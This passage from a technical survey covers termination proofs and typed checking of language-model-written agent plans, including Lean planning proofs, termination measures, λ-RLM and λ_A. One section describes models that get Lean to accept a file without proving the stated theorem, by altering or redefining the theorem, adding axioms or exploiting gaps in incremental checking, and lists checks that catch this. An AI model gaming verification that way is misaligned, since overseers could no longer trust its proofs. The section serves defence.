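sent (plan invoices) - overdueCount invoices = 0
```

With two overdue invoices and no reminders, the left side is 0 − 2, which is 0 in Lean, so a plan that sends nothing satisfies the claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an automatic checker that flags subtractions on natural numbers unless it can prove that the result isn't cut off at zero. A related checker looks for divisions by numbers that might be zero, since Lean, like Turner, defines the result of dividing by zero as 0.

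A precise statement of the invoice plan's goal, that the customers who get reminders are those with overdue invoices, would be almost the plan itself. In Spanner, the goal fits on one line, while the program has nine definitions. A theorem helps most in cases like Spanner, where a person can judge the goal more easily than the steps.

### What people supplied

For each domain, Stein and colleagues gave the model the PDDL file and a pseudocode strategy, which they had taken from the earlier Python project, checked, and revised where necessary. They supplied these because they were more interested in the proofs than in finding strategies.

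They also wrote the conditions for valid tasks. The PDDL file contains no such conditions, so the researchers worked them out from sources such as example tasks and the programs that generate test tasks. For Spanner, the conditions include the following:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- No place can be reached from itself.
- All nuts are loose at the start.
- The goal is for all nuts to be tight.

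Because of the last condition, the model's `solve` never uses its argument `g`, which contains the goal. The condition on spanners matters just as much. With one spanner and two nuts, `tightenAll` skips the second nut without warning, and the theorem doesn't apply. In Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, the conditions must exclude towers in which two blocks each stand on the other.

Finally, the researchers wrote invariants, which are facts that are true at the start and stay true after every action. For example, each nut is either tight or loose. The model could have derived the invariants from the other conditions, but providing them left it less to do. A separate program generated helper lemmas about what each action leaves unchanged, and the model had up to five attempts to prove that every action preserves the invariants.

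Stein and colleagues treat the conditions as part of the problem, since anyone who wants a general plan has to decide which tasks it should solve. The user of an office agent would rarely write such conditions, so the model probably would, and they would need as much scrutiny as the plan. If they contradicted one another, for example by requiring a nut to be both loose and tight at the start, no task would meet them, and the theorem would be true for every program, including one that returns an empty list. An organisation could catch this by having Lean prove that at least one real task meets the conditions.

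### Keeping the model from changing the question

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended theorem. Stein and colleagues name three ways this can happen. The model can change the theorem, either directly or by redefining the symbols in it. It can rely on an extra axiom, or it can exploit a gap in Lean's incremental checking, which doesn't recheck the whole file after each change.

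They used four checks:

1. They rejected code that changes how Lean reads later code, such as new notation or macros.
2. They verified that the final file contains the theorem exactly as they had written it.
3. They verified that the proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms. This also catches `sorry`, which Lean implements as an axiom.
4. They rebuilt the whole file from scratch and ran Lean's standalone checker on it.

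None of the four checks for `partial`, so the program with `search` could pass them. Test runs would probably expose that program because it hangs on every task, but they might miss one that hangs only on large tasks. The Spanner program doesn't use `partial`.

A similar problem arises when a model adds a termination argument to an existing program. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) has models write loop measures into the code as assertions. It first checks that the rest of the program is unchanged, then that all the required assertions are present, and finally whether they are true. Without the first check, a model could make the proof easy by changing the loop.

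### Results on thirteen domains

The model wrote a generalised plan for each of 13 domains. If Lean rejected the code, or if the plan failed on one of six small test tasks, the model received the error and could try again, up to four times. The first version passed in ten domains, and the second passed in the other three. Because the model got feedback on these six tasks, they don't measure how well the plans work on new ones.

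To prove the theorem, the model first tried to write the complete proof at once, with up to six corrections. This worked in 7 domains. In the other 6, it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go. For these, Stein and colleagues asked for a sketch with all the lemmas the proof needed, some of them still unproved. Lean then checked the pieces one at a time, and the model repaired only the piece that failed. The process stopped if the same piece failed six times in a row. This produced proofs for 5 more domains. The table shows some examples:

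| Domain | Method | Model calls for the proof | Lemmas and definitions the model wrote for it | Time for the plan | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Whole proof | 3 | 9 | 36 s | 495 s |
| Satellite | Whole proof | 4 | 17 | 224 s | 1,383 s |
| Miconic | Piece by piece | 11 | 27 | 204 s | 1,302 s |
| Spanner | Piece by piece | 36 | 46 | 214 s | 2,735 s |
| Rovers | Piece by piece | 45 | 66 | 307 s | 2,914 s |
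| Transport | No proof | – | – | 239 s | – |

The total time ranged from 531 seconds for Heavy to 3,221 seconds for Rovers across the 12 domains with proofs. Proving the theorem took about 5 to 14 times as long as writing the plan. Even the shortest time, about nine minutes, is a long wait for an office plan that runs once, but a generalised plan needs its proof only once and can then solve any number of tasks.

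The Transport plan may be correct even though its proof is missing. It solved all the easy and medium test tasks from a 2023 planning competition, but those results don't show whether it solves every task. The proofs were written to answer that question.

The choice of domains favoured the method somewhat. The researchers left out four of the 17 domains in the earlier Python study: Beluga because language models have trouble finding any general plan for it, Minigrid and Visitall because it was hard to specify which tasks are solvable, and Gripper because it was too similar to another domain. For every remaining domain except Rovers, people had already proved by hand that the earlier plans worked, so the model was mostly formalising arguments known to exist. The result for Rovers goes further because no such proof was available.

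Stein and colleagues' success rate is much higher than that in an earlier test of verified programming, but they used a newer model and gave it a strategy, helper lemmas and many rounds of feedback. The earlier test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), asked models to write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs, and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't show how much the language matters.

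### Language models that look for measures

Fuel works well when the author knows a generous upper limit. When there isn't one, or the author wants to keep the original algorithm, someone has to find a measure. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026, Interactive Theorem Proving) tests how well language models do this in ACL2s, a prover that, like Lean, requires its functions to terminate.

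This is one of their examples, with the values of a suitable measure below it:

```
f(x, y):  stop if x < 0, otherwise call f(x + y, y - 1)

x               3    5    6    6    5    3    0   -4
y               2    1    0   -1   -2   -3   -4   -5
(y+1)² + 2x    15   14   13   12   11   10    9   stop
```

Neither x nor y can be the measure on its own, because x grows at first and y has no lower limit. The expression in the last line falls by 1 with each call and can't be negative while x is at least 0. In Lean, an author could put such an expression after `termination_by`.

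The researchers used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B. The model proposes a measure, and ACL2s tries to prove that it decreases. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for a counterexample, and the model receives the counterexample or the prover's report on the failed proof.

The base collection contained 42 functions from a university course and from competitions for termination provers. In one configuration, gpt-oss-120b solved 70 per cent of the course problems and 93 per cent of the competition problems, while the analysis built into ACL2s solved 65 and 63 per cent respectively. Since solutions to these problems might be in the models' training data, Medley and Manolios also constructed hundreds of new functions by combining existing ones. The simplest kind, which they called stacked, takes an extra Boolean argument and behaves like the first original function if it is true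 and like the second if it is false.

On the stacked problems, with thirty minutes for each, the best method used ACL2s to split each function into its separate loops. The model then found a measure for each loop that ACL2s couldn't handle itself, and ACL2s combined the measures into a proof for the whole function. This method solved 39 per cent more problems than the better model alone, and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone.

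The main weakness of gpt-oss-120b was splitting the problem. If the model solves one function in 80 per cent of its attempts and another in 50 per cent, it should solve the stacked pair in about 40 per cent, provided that it recognises the two parts. Medley and Manolios compared expected and actual success rates for ten difficult pairs, and the model matched or fell below the expected rate on seven of them. Telling it how they had constructed the functions and how to split them made little difference.

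On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes kept retrying the same measure with a slightly larger constant, such as 3121, then 3122, then 3123, until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The built-in analysis solved nine stacked problems that the model did not, although that number might change in another run. The model succeeded only once in twenty attempts at a course exercise that ACL2s proves automatically.

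ACL2s can't prove without help that one of the functions terminates, but the model found a measure for it in two of twenty attempts. The function triples a and doubles b as long as a is positive and smaller than b. Both numbers grow, but b shrinks relative to a, so the model's measure, 3b/a rounded down, decreases at each step. If a is 10 and b is 17, the measure is 5, then 3, and then the function stops.

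Both models did best when they saw the latest error but not their earlier attempts. For gpt-oss-120b, asking again without any feedback was among the four best configurations. An agent that keeps all its rejected plans in context may therefore do worse than one that keeps only the last rejection, though the effect could differ for stronger models.

All the functions in this experiment terminate, and the model could not change them. A model that writes its own plan can choose a form that needs no termination measure, as in Spanner. This may be easier than proving that a less convenient form terminates.

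### Measurements for Idris and Agda

The one relevant measurement for Idris comes from *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026), which tested GPT-5 on the 56 Idris exercises on the teaching website Exercism. Without help, the model solved 22 (the paper's other figures imply 23), compared with 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang. It solved 34 with access to an Idris reference manual, and 54 when it received the compiler's errors and the failed tests for up to 20 rounds.

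Most of the errors in the first attempts were superficial. Li and Krishnamachari counted 123 undefined names and 111 ambiguous expressions, but only one error about totality or termination. This doesn't show that GPT-5 can easily write total programs. The paper doesn't mention requiring totality, and its sample template lacks the line `%default total`. Without that line, Idris accepts a function that handles every input but may run forever. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the exercises' many published solutions in training.

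The evidence for Agda consists of case reports. *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (Carranza, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex formalised a theorem about maps between spheres. Codex finished between 3 and 25 June 2026, after repeated prompting, and no person wrote any of the code. The researchers attribute Codex's success partly to existing proofs of the same results in other libraries, which it could learn from.

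Two other projects gave Anthropic's Claude Code smaller roles. In *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda* (2026), a person worked out each proof step and named the lemmas to use. Claude Code turned these sketches into Agda code that passed the type checker and then needed only minor style changes. For *Logical Relations on Display* (2026), it wrote routine code, such as a construction that mirrors an existing one, and the researchers reviewed everything.

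These reports show that models can write long Agda proofs, but not how often the models fail. There seems to be no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often a model's Agda code passes the termination checker, or that requires a model's Idris programs to be total. The closest evidence comes from Lean and ACL2s, where the tasks were planning domains and short recursive functions, and none of the programs had to wait for a server.

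## An experiment replacing free-form agent code with fixed combinators

Few experiments have measured what an agent gains or loses when it cannot write its plan as free-form code. In March 2026, Roy, Ji and colleagues tested this in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* using questions about long texts. They compared Python programs that a model writes freely with programs that a system called λ-RLM builds from a few ready-made functions.

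### Recursive language models

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy often drops well before the window is full. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, therefore keep the text out of the window. Their method, RLM, stores the text as a variable in a Python session and tells the model little more than its length, its first lines and how to access the rest. The model then works in a loop:

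```
while True:
    code    = model(history)
    output  = run(code)
    history = history + code + shortened(output)
    if the code has set Final: return Final
```

The code can call a model on any piece of the text, including from inside a loop. For example, one task in OOLONG, a benchmark that tests counting and comparing across long texts, gives a list of questions and asks whether those about locations are more or less common than those about human beings. In a run shown in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the model's program cut a list of 787 questions into batches of 20, had a model label the questions in each batch by category, and counted the labels in Python. The program made 41 calls. For a list of 6,374 questions, the model wrote essentially the same program, which made 321 calls.

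On OOLONG texts of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 per cent when it read the whole text and 56 per cent as an RLM. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer is a list of matching pairs of entries, the same change raised its score from 0.1 to 58 per cent.

The loop has no built-in end. The history grows with every round, so the context window eventually limits the number of rounds, but the code within a single round can run forever or start any number of calls. Zhang and colleagues list "exploding sub-call costs" among the possible side effects. They also found that Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model, made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 when writing these programs.

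### Ready-made functions and one recursion

A combinator is a function designed to be joined with others into a larger program. (In lambda calculus, the word means a function whose body uses nothing except its own arguments.) λ-RLM has seven, besides the call to the model:

| Combinator | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SPLIT` | Cuts a text into k consecutive pieces |
| `PEEK` | Returns the part of a text between two positions |
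| `MAP` | Applies a function to every element of a list |
| `FILTER` | Keeps the elements that pass a test |
| `REDUCE` | Combines a list into one value, as a fold does |
| `CONCAT` | Joins a list of texts |
| `CROSS` | Forms all pairs from two lists |

A single recursion connects them:

```
solve(text) =
  if length(text) <= limit
  then ask_model(text)
  else REDUCE(combine, MAP(solve, SPLIT(text, k)))
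```

The model is given the beginning of the text and its length, and picks one of six task types, such as search, aggregate or pairwise. It doesn't write the program itself. For each type, the designers have fixed a sequence of combinators and a way to combine the partial answers. An ordinary program, the planner, then chooses `k` and `limit`. If the whole text fits in the context window, the planner instead sends it to the model in one call.

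The plain invoice plan would also fit this style, with a `FILTER` for overdue invoices, a `MAP` that sends the reminders, and a count. The paged variant would not, because the planner needs the length of the input before it starts.

### A long text in pieces

Roy and colleagues trace one OOLONG task, a list of 1,000 questions with 131,000 tokens, for a model with a window of 32,000:

```
choose the task type: aggregate                        1 model call
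SPLIT into 5 pieces of about 26,200 tokens
MAP: count the categories in each piece                5 model calls
    piece 1: description 45, numeric value 52, ...
    ...
    piece 5: description 33, numeric value 42, ...
REDUCE by adding: description 200, numeric value 240, ...
```

The answer, that descriptions are less common than numeric values, took six calls and cost $0.17.

Longer texts may need several levels of splitting. The depth d is the smallest number of levels after which the pieces are no longer than the limit, and the number of model calls is kᵈ + 1, including the call that picks the task type. For a text of a million tokens and a limit of 26,000, the choice of k matters a great deal:

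| Pieces per split | Depth | Size of the smallest pieces | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15,625 | 65 |
| 5 | 3 | 8,000 | 126 |
| 39 | 1 | about 25,641 | 40 |

This number, which Roy and colleagues call exact, is exact only for plans that process every piece and combine the results in ordinary code. Plans that filter out pieces make fewer calls, and plans for summaries make more because a model also writes the combined answer.

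### What makes the recursion stop

Roy and colleagues prove that `solve` always finishes if the model answers every input that fits in its window within a bounded time, all the combinators are total, k is at least 2, and the limit does not exceed the window. The proof uses well-founded recursion on length. A text longer than the limit splits into shorter pieces, so after finitely many levels every piece is within the limit. The proof does not account for the instructions that the model receives along with each piece, so the limit must also leave room for them.

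The termination proof doesn't use types, even though the system is described as a "typed functional runtime". The type of `SPLIT` specifies only that it takes a text and a number and returns a list of texts. A call with k = 1 therefore type-checks, but it returns the whole text as one piece, so `solve` would call itself on the same text forever. Termination depends on the planner's choice of k and on how `SPLIT` uses it.

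The Y-combinator of the paper's title doesn't help either. It is a function that makes recursion possible without names:

```
Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))        Y g = g (Y g)
```

The Y combinator contains the self-application `x x`, which Dhall's type checker rejects. A typed language can instead provide a built-in function, `fix`, that does the same thing by turning a function from A to A into a value of type A. But then `fix (λx. x)` is well typed and never finishes, so total languages leave out such a function.

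The only written criticism seems to be *Ingest*, a note in a personal knowledge base. It suggests that the lambda calculus may be mathematical branding, and that an ordinary program with the same functions and planner might deliver most of the benefit. The project's released code is a Python package.

Agda would reject `solve`, as it rejected `rounds` and the recursion through `map`. But since the planner calculates the depth in advance, the depth can serve as fuel:

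```
solve : Nat → Text → Text
solve zero    t = ask t
solve (suc d) t =
  if fits t then ask t else merge (map (solve d) (split t))
```

Agda accepts this version whatever `split` does, provided that `split` and the other functions are total. If `split` returned the whole text as one piece, the function would still finish, but it would send the model a text that is too long. Ruling that out requires a separate proof about the size of the pieces, which Roy and colleagues did on paper.

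### Cost and accuracy

A plan of this kind has a cost that the planner can estimate before the run. If T(n) is the cost for a text of n tokens, then

```
T(n) = k · T(n / k) + cost of combining k results
```

down to the limit, where T is the price of one model call. This assumes that a longer prompt never costs less. From the formula, Roy and colleagues derive that k = 2 is always cheapest. However, they minimise an upper bound on the cost, and the bound greatly overestimates the number of calls when k is large. In the million-token example, splitting in two takes 65 calls and splitting into 39 takes 40.

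The planner sets k to the square root of n · c / m, rounded up, instead of using k = 2. Here c is the price of an input token and m is the cost of combining results. When a program only adds up counts, combining is free, so m is zero and the formula divides by zero. Elsewhere, the paper gives k = 2 as an example of a bad choice because it produces too few pieces. *Ingest* also points out the mismatch between the theorem and the planner.

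The accuracy claim has a more serious problem. Roy and colleagues' lower bound assumes that every piece must be right. If the model is right about each piece 95 per cent of the time, and there are 25 pieces in two levels, the bound is 0.95²⁵, or 28 per cent. But the planner's test multiplies in the model's accuracy only once per level, which gives 0.95², or 90 per cent, and so meets the target of 80 per cent. The claim that accuracy falls only as a power of the text's length also counts the model's accuracy once per level, so it doesn't follow from their bound. The real accuracy may still be better than the bound, because a comparison of two categories can be right even if a few counts are wrong.

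Whether splitting the input helps also depends on the task. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes three sources of error: connections between pieces that no single call covers, model confusion that grows with input length, and mistakes in combining results. Splitting helps when confusion grows faster than input length and the connections between pieces are manageable.

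### Results

Roy and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-405B, on tasks taken from Zhang and colleagues' study. Each model served both as the author of the RLM code and as the reader of the pieces. They ran every configuration twice. The scores are averages over the nine models:

| Task | Questions | Free-form RLM | λ-RLM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH (find a phrase hidden in unrelated text) | 100 | 17.0% | 36.7% | 3.6× |
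| OOLONG | 50 | 36.7% | 55.0% | 4.2× |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 17.1% | 45.7% | 6.2× |
| CodeQA (questions about a code repository) | 23 | 33.7% | 44.5% | 3.1× |

λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task. It won all 12 with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the medium ones, and 6 of 12 with the strongest. With Qwen3-8B, the average over the four tasks rose from 13.8 to 35.7 per cent. With Llama-3.1-405B, it rose only from 55.3 to 57.9 per cent, and that gain comes entirely from OOLONG-Pairs. Over the other three tasks, free-form code averaged 59.4 per cent and λ-RLM 55.7.

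Four of the seven wins for free-form code were on CodeQA. Roy and colleagues explain that strong models wrote programs that cut the code at function boundaries, chose which files to read, or reread a part, which the fixed plans can't do. Some of these wins are too small to mean much. With 23 questions, one answer changes the score by more than four points, and free-form code's lead with Llama-70B on CodeQA was 2.6 points.

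The paper has much less evidence on cost than on time. It has no table of costs or call counts, only the trace that cost $0.17. Roy and colleagues compare that trace with an example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, a free-form run that cost $1.12 and gave a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, RLM runs on OOLONG with GPT-5 cost $0.43 on average.

Further tests changed one part of λ-RLM at a time, using Qwen3-8B on OOLONG. Choosing k at random lowered the score from 48.3 to 31.5 per cent, and always using the plan for classification lowered it to 41.2. Having the model combine the partial results, instead of adding them in code, lowered the score by 4.7 points and raised the time from 62 to 108 seconds. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) likewise attributes RLM's strength on OOLONG to code that counts and filters exactly.

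### Reasons to be cautious about the figures

Some of the published results are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The algorithm passes a text to the model whole if it fits in the model's window. Llama-3.1-405B has a window of 128,000 tokens and the tests are supposed to range from 8,000 to 128,000, so λ-RLM should behave like a direct call on most of them. But on OOLONG-Pairs, the direct call scored 0.2 per cent and λ-RLM scored 64.3. If the results gave equal weight to five lengths, λ-RLM could not have averaged much more than 20, even with a perfect score on the longest texts. Either nearly all of these tests used the longest texts, or Roy and colleagues ran a system that splits texts the published algorithm leaves whole.

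With a direct call, Qwen3-235B scored 44.0 on OOLONG, 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs and 24.0 on CodeQA. In the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues reported exactly the same three scores for GPT-5, which Roy and colleagues didn't test. One match would be unsurprising because the test sets are small, but three need an explanation.

The released code doesn't settle these questions. According to the README of the project's repository, lambda-calculus-LLM's *λ-RLM*, the benchmark called "oolong" loads question-answering examples from LongBench-v2, a different collection, and the list of supported datasets doesn't include OOLONG-Pairs. The README's sample command also caps the free-form method at 8 rounds, so in that setup that method's outer loop can't run forever either. No independent replication of the results seems to exist.

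### Two changes at once

Even if all the figures are right, the experiment doesn't show that models write better plans in a restricted language, because in λ-RLM the model doesn't write a plan. Roy and colleagues changed the language and also had people who knew the kinds of task in the test do the decomposition instead of the model. In their plan for OOLONG-Pairs, the model labels the entries, and code then forms the pairs (499,500 for 1,000 entries) without model calls. Roy and colleagues say that free-form RLM has to use the model for this step, but Python can also form the pairs without model calls if the model writes the code that way.

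Their test of replacing the combinators with free-form code doesn't separate the two changes, because it repeats the RLM baseline. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that knowing how to split a task matters a lot on its own. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent directly and 50.6 per cent as an RLM. When the prompt also contained hints on how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6 per cent, still with free-form code. On OOLONG, example runs in the prompt improved both the score and the model's first attempt at a decomposition, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

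Other systems make only one of the two changes. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model decides how to divide the work but writes typed code, and the compiler returns errors to the model until the code passes. In *LCM* (2026), the model decides when to process a file piece by piece, but a built-in map operation runs the loop. Testing all these systems with the same models and tasks could show how much each change contributes, but the test would also need a free-form agent given λ-RLM's decomposition as a hint.

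The free-form baseline could be stronger too. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of RLM runs from unrelated tasks, which improved its results as an RLM by a median of 28 per cent. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a small model matched GPT-5.4 on OOLONG texts above 40,000 tokens after being trained to divide long documents among agents with 8,000 tokens each. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) keeps free-form programs but searches among several candidates. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites GPT-5 scores on another selection of OOLONG tasks of 71.75 per cent for a free-form coding agent and 64.38 per cent for RLM.

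## Typed models of existing agent workflows

Many developers set up an agent by listing a language model, some tools and an instruction in a configuration file or a short script, without writing a proof or a recursive program. A framework such as LangChain or CrewAI adds the loop. Researchers have recently started to build typed models of such agents, so that a checker can examine existing workflows.

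### Step limits and the loops they miss

An agent framework runs a loop that prompts the model for an action, performs it, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. The loop ends when the model returns no further action. Because that might never happen, the frameworks limit the number of steps, which is a form of fuel. LangChain's limit is `max_iterations`, CrewAI's is `max_iter`, and LangGraph has a recursion limit. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds `max_turns`.

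A limit only helps if it covers the loop that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, give an example from an open-source project called bisheng. The code wraps a language model, so the rest of the program treats it as a single model call. Simplified, it looks like this:

```python
def generate(messages):
    reason = None
    while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
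        result = model(messages)
        reason = result.finish_reason
        for call in result.tool_calls:
            if call.name == "$web_search":
                messages += [result, call.arguments]
            else:
                break
    return result
```

The `break` exits only the inner loop, so a model that keeps requesting web searches keeps the outer loop running, with a longer conversation each time. If the model requests any other tool, the messages stay the same and the program resends them. A step limit outside this function would count all these iterations as one step.

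Hou and colleagues built a tool that looks for such loops without running the agent. It works out which model calls, tools and handovers between agents can lead to which others, then searches for cycles that reach a costly action and have no limit. It reported 74 cases in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The researchers don't report how many loops the tool missed. The tool accepts a program unless it finds a suspicious loop, whereas Agda's termination checker rejects a recursive definition unless it can show that the recursion ends.

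### The bounded loop of λ_A

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, presents a typed lambda calculus in which every loop has a limit. A compiler translates configuration files into it. A model call becomes a function from text to text, and a list of tools becomes a case distinction with one branch per tool. An agent with the setting `maxSteps: 20` becomes a loop written fix₂₀. These two rules define the loop:

```
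fix₀ e v  =  v
fixₙ e v  =  e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v          for n > 0
```

Here `e` is the body of the loop and `v` is the current state, usually the conversation so far. The body receives a copy of the loop as its first argument, with the limit lowered by one, and starts the next round by calling that copy. For an agent that carries out the invoice plan, the body could be:

```
body = λself. λx.
  case ask_model x of
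    fetch      ⇒ self (x + fetch_invoices())
    remind c   ⇒ self (x + send_reminder(c))
    terminate  ⇒ x
```

The `+` adds a tool's answer to the conversation. The `terminate` branch returns the conversation unchanged and doesn't call `self`, so it ends the loop. With a limit of 3 and the usual three invoices, a run might go as follows:

```
fix₃ body x0
  = body (λx. fix₂ body x) x0     the model chooses fetch
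  = fix₂ body x1                  x1 also contains the invoices
  = body (λx. fix₁ body x) x1     the model chooses remind Ash
  = fix₁ body x2
  = body (λx. fix₀ body x) x2     the model chooses remind Cole
  = fix₀ body x3
  = x3                            the limit has run out
```

Ash and Cole have their reminders, although the model never chose `terminate`. With a limit of 2, the loop would have returned x2, and Cole would have received nothing. Both results are texts, so their type doesn't distinguish a complete run from one that ran out of rounds. The Idris version of the paged plan had a separate result, `Stopped`, to make this distinction. Liu's overview says that fix₀ produces a stuck term, which would make the failure visible, but the formal rule returns the input.

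The termination theorem states that fixₙ finishes after at most n unfoldings (uses of the second rule) for every body and every starting state, if each model call and tool call returns. Hancock and Setzer's trees need the same assumption about outside calls. Liu also checked the theory in Coq, a proof language comparable to Lean, using axioms that declare model and tool calls to be total functions. Liu acknowledges that real services can time out or refuse requests.

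The theorem should also require a well-typed body. A body containing the self-application that Dhall rejects would never finish its first round. λ_A's types exclude self-application for the same reason.

### A body that calls itself twice

Liu proves the limit of n by induction. A loop with limit 0 returns immediately. For a larger limit, the body runs once and passes control to a loop with limit n − 1, so the total is 1 + (n − 1) = n. This step relies on a sentence in the proof which states that the body can call `self` "at most once per unfolding". Nothing in the calculus enforces that. The typing rule asks only that the body turn a function from τ to τ into another function from τ to τ, and this body does so:

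```
twice = λself. λx. self (self x)
```

Each round now starts two shorter loops. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings for a limit of n, then:

```
U(0) = 0
U(n) = 1 + 2 · U(n − 1)

n       1    2    3    4    ...    20
U(n)    1    3    7    15   ...    1,048,575
```

In general, U(n) is 2ⁿ − 1. The theorem is right that the run ends but wrong about the number of rounds. It would be true if "unfoldings" meant nesting depth, which never exceeds n, but the proof adds up all the rounds, and the paper's cost result depends on that total.

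Liu reports a Coq development of 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, with no proof left unfinished. One of the theorems is that bounded loops terminate, but the paper doesn't print its Coq statement, so the proof doesn't settle the question. A limit of n on the total number of rounds doesn't hold for `twice`. If the Coq axioms are consistent, the theorem must therefore restrict the loop body, count something other than total rounds, or prove only that the run ends.

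The stronger claim holds for ordinary agents because the compiler produces bodies like the invoice example, with at most one call to `self` in each branch. But an agent that splits a job in half and gives each half to a copy of itself would have the same form as `twice`. Similarly, λ-RLM's `solve` function calls itself on every piece of a text. λ_A could rule out such bodies with graded types, which can count how often a function uses its argument. Liu mentions graded types as a later extension for predicting costs.

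### What a round costs

Liu derives from the termination theorem that a run costs at most n times the price of its most expensive outside call. With a limit of 20 rounds and a model that costs $0.01 per call, the maximum is $0.20. The proof assumes one outside call per round, although the same sentence describes two, one to the model and one to a tool. The paper's table of measured runs counts two calls per round for agents of this kind. For a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds, the predicted maximum is 40 calls, and the agent made 15. The accompanying text gives the maximum price as $0.40.

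The five runs in the table stayed within their predicted limits, but they were factorial calculations and simple agent loops, so they didn't test a body like `twice`. If every round of `twice` also made one model call at $0.01, a limit of 20 would allow a bill of $10,485.75. At two seconds per call, Liu's figure for a typical delay, the run would take 24 days.

A fixed price per call is also a simplification, since each round resends the whole conversation to the model. If the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per round, the model reads 210,000 tokens over twenty rounds, compared with 20,000 for twenty calls of the original length. The formula still holds if it uses the price of the longest call, but the person setting the budget can't know that call's length before the run.

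### What 835 configuration files leave out

Liu used the calculus to write a checker and ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It classed 786 (94.1 per cent) as structurally incomplete. The most common reasons were a missing `terminate` tool (483 files), an empty instruction to the model (282) and a missing model name (51).

A file is "incomplete" if it doesn't translate on its own into a complete λ_A program. The agent may still run and terminate without crashing, because Python code or the framework often supplies the missing part. More than half of the files, 441, came from CrewAI, whose developers define tools in Python.

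Liu read the repositories behind a random sample of 50 warnings from the other frameworks and found that the part was missing in 27 cases, a precision of 54 per cent. Only 11 of the 28 warnings about empty instructions were correct. When the checker also read the Python code, it dropped 22 of the 23 false warnings, raising precision to 96 per cent. On a larger sample of 175 warnings, reading the code raised precision from 51 to 100 per cent, but the checker also dropped one correct warning. The correct answers for the 75 CrewAI cases in that sample were based on knowledge of how the framework works, not on reading each file.

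A later version of the checker divides the 483 files without a `terminate` tool according to what else could stop the agent:

| Way to stop | Files |
|---|---|
| The framework decides when the agent has finished | 300 |
| A limit on the number of rounds | 95 |
| None found | 88 |

The last row covers about a tenth of all the configurations. Liu calls these cases real risks and estimates that fewer than 5 per cent are false alarms. Hou and colleagues studied program code, and reviewers confirmed unbounded loops by hand in 0.7 per cent of projects. That rate isn't comparable with the tenth above, which comes from configuration files.

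The 88 files also can't be expressed exactly in λ_A, because every loop in the calculus has a numeric limit and these agents have none. A translation has to add a limit, so the termination theorem applies to the translation and not to the agent that runs.

There is little evidence that a translated program behaves like the original agent. Liu claims identical results for five frameworks, based on 125 tests that all passed. In sixty of them, a model performed simple operations, such as adding one to a number or combining two truth values. According to the paper's description, the tests compared each result with the one expected under the calculus, not with the output of LangGraph or CrewAI for the same configuration.

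### Lean4Agent and what it takes on trust

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the steps of a workflow fit together. Each workflow is a file in which each step gives a model an instruction and names the variables it reads and writes. Lean4Agent translates the file into a Lean record that lists the steps and the connections between them.

Because such a record is data rather than a Lean function, Lean's rules on recursion don't apply to the workflow's loops, and a connection may lead back to an earlier step. Wang and colleagues don't describe a test for whether a workflow ends.

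Lean4Agent checks how information flows between steps. Some checks are structural, such as whether an earlier step or an initial setting provides every variable that a step reads. Others compare a step's preconditions, which must hold before it runs, with the postconditions that should hold after earlier steps. In one faulty workflow for answering questions about research papers, a step produced a list named `snippets`, with a text and a source for each entry. The next step expected a list named `passages`, with quotations and page numbers, and a summary that no step had written. Lean4Agent reported the unmet precondition before any model ran.

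The invoice plan could fail in the same way. If the fetching step stored names under `client` and the reminding step looked for `customer`, the check would find the mismatch before the plan sent any mail.

After a run, Lean4Agent compares the conditions with what happened to find the step that went wrong. Lean or an ordinary program tests the precise conditions, and a language model judges the vague ones, such as whether there is enough evidence that a repair is complete.

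Before a run, though, there is no result to test. Lean4Agent therefore assumes that every model step does what its conditions say. The assumption is an axiom in Lean (with shortened names):

```
axiom llmExecAxiom (node : SemanticWorkflowNode) (env : SemanticEnv)
    (pre : node.precond env) : ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

Wang and colleagues assume that if a step's preconditions hold in the current state, its postconditions hold in some later state. They justify this by noting that models usually do well on short tasks. Under this assumption, a postcondition in the invoice plan such as "every overdue customer has a reminder" would count as achievable without any evidence.

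As the paper prints it, the axiom also makes Lean's logic inconsistent. It covers every possible step, and the definition of a step lets an author choose any conditions, including a postcondition that is never true:

```
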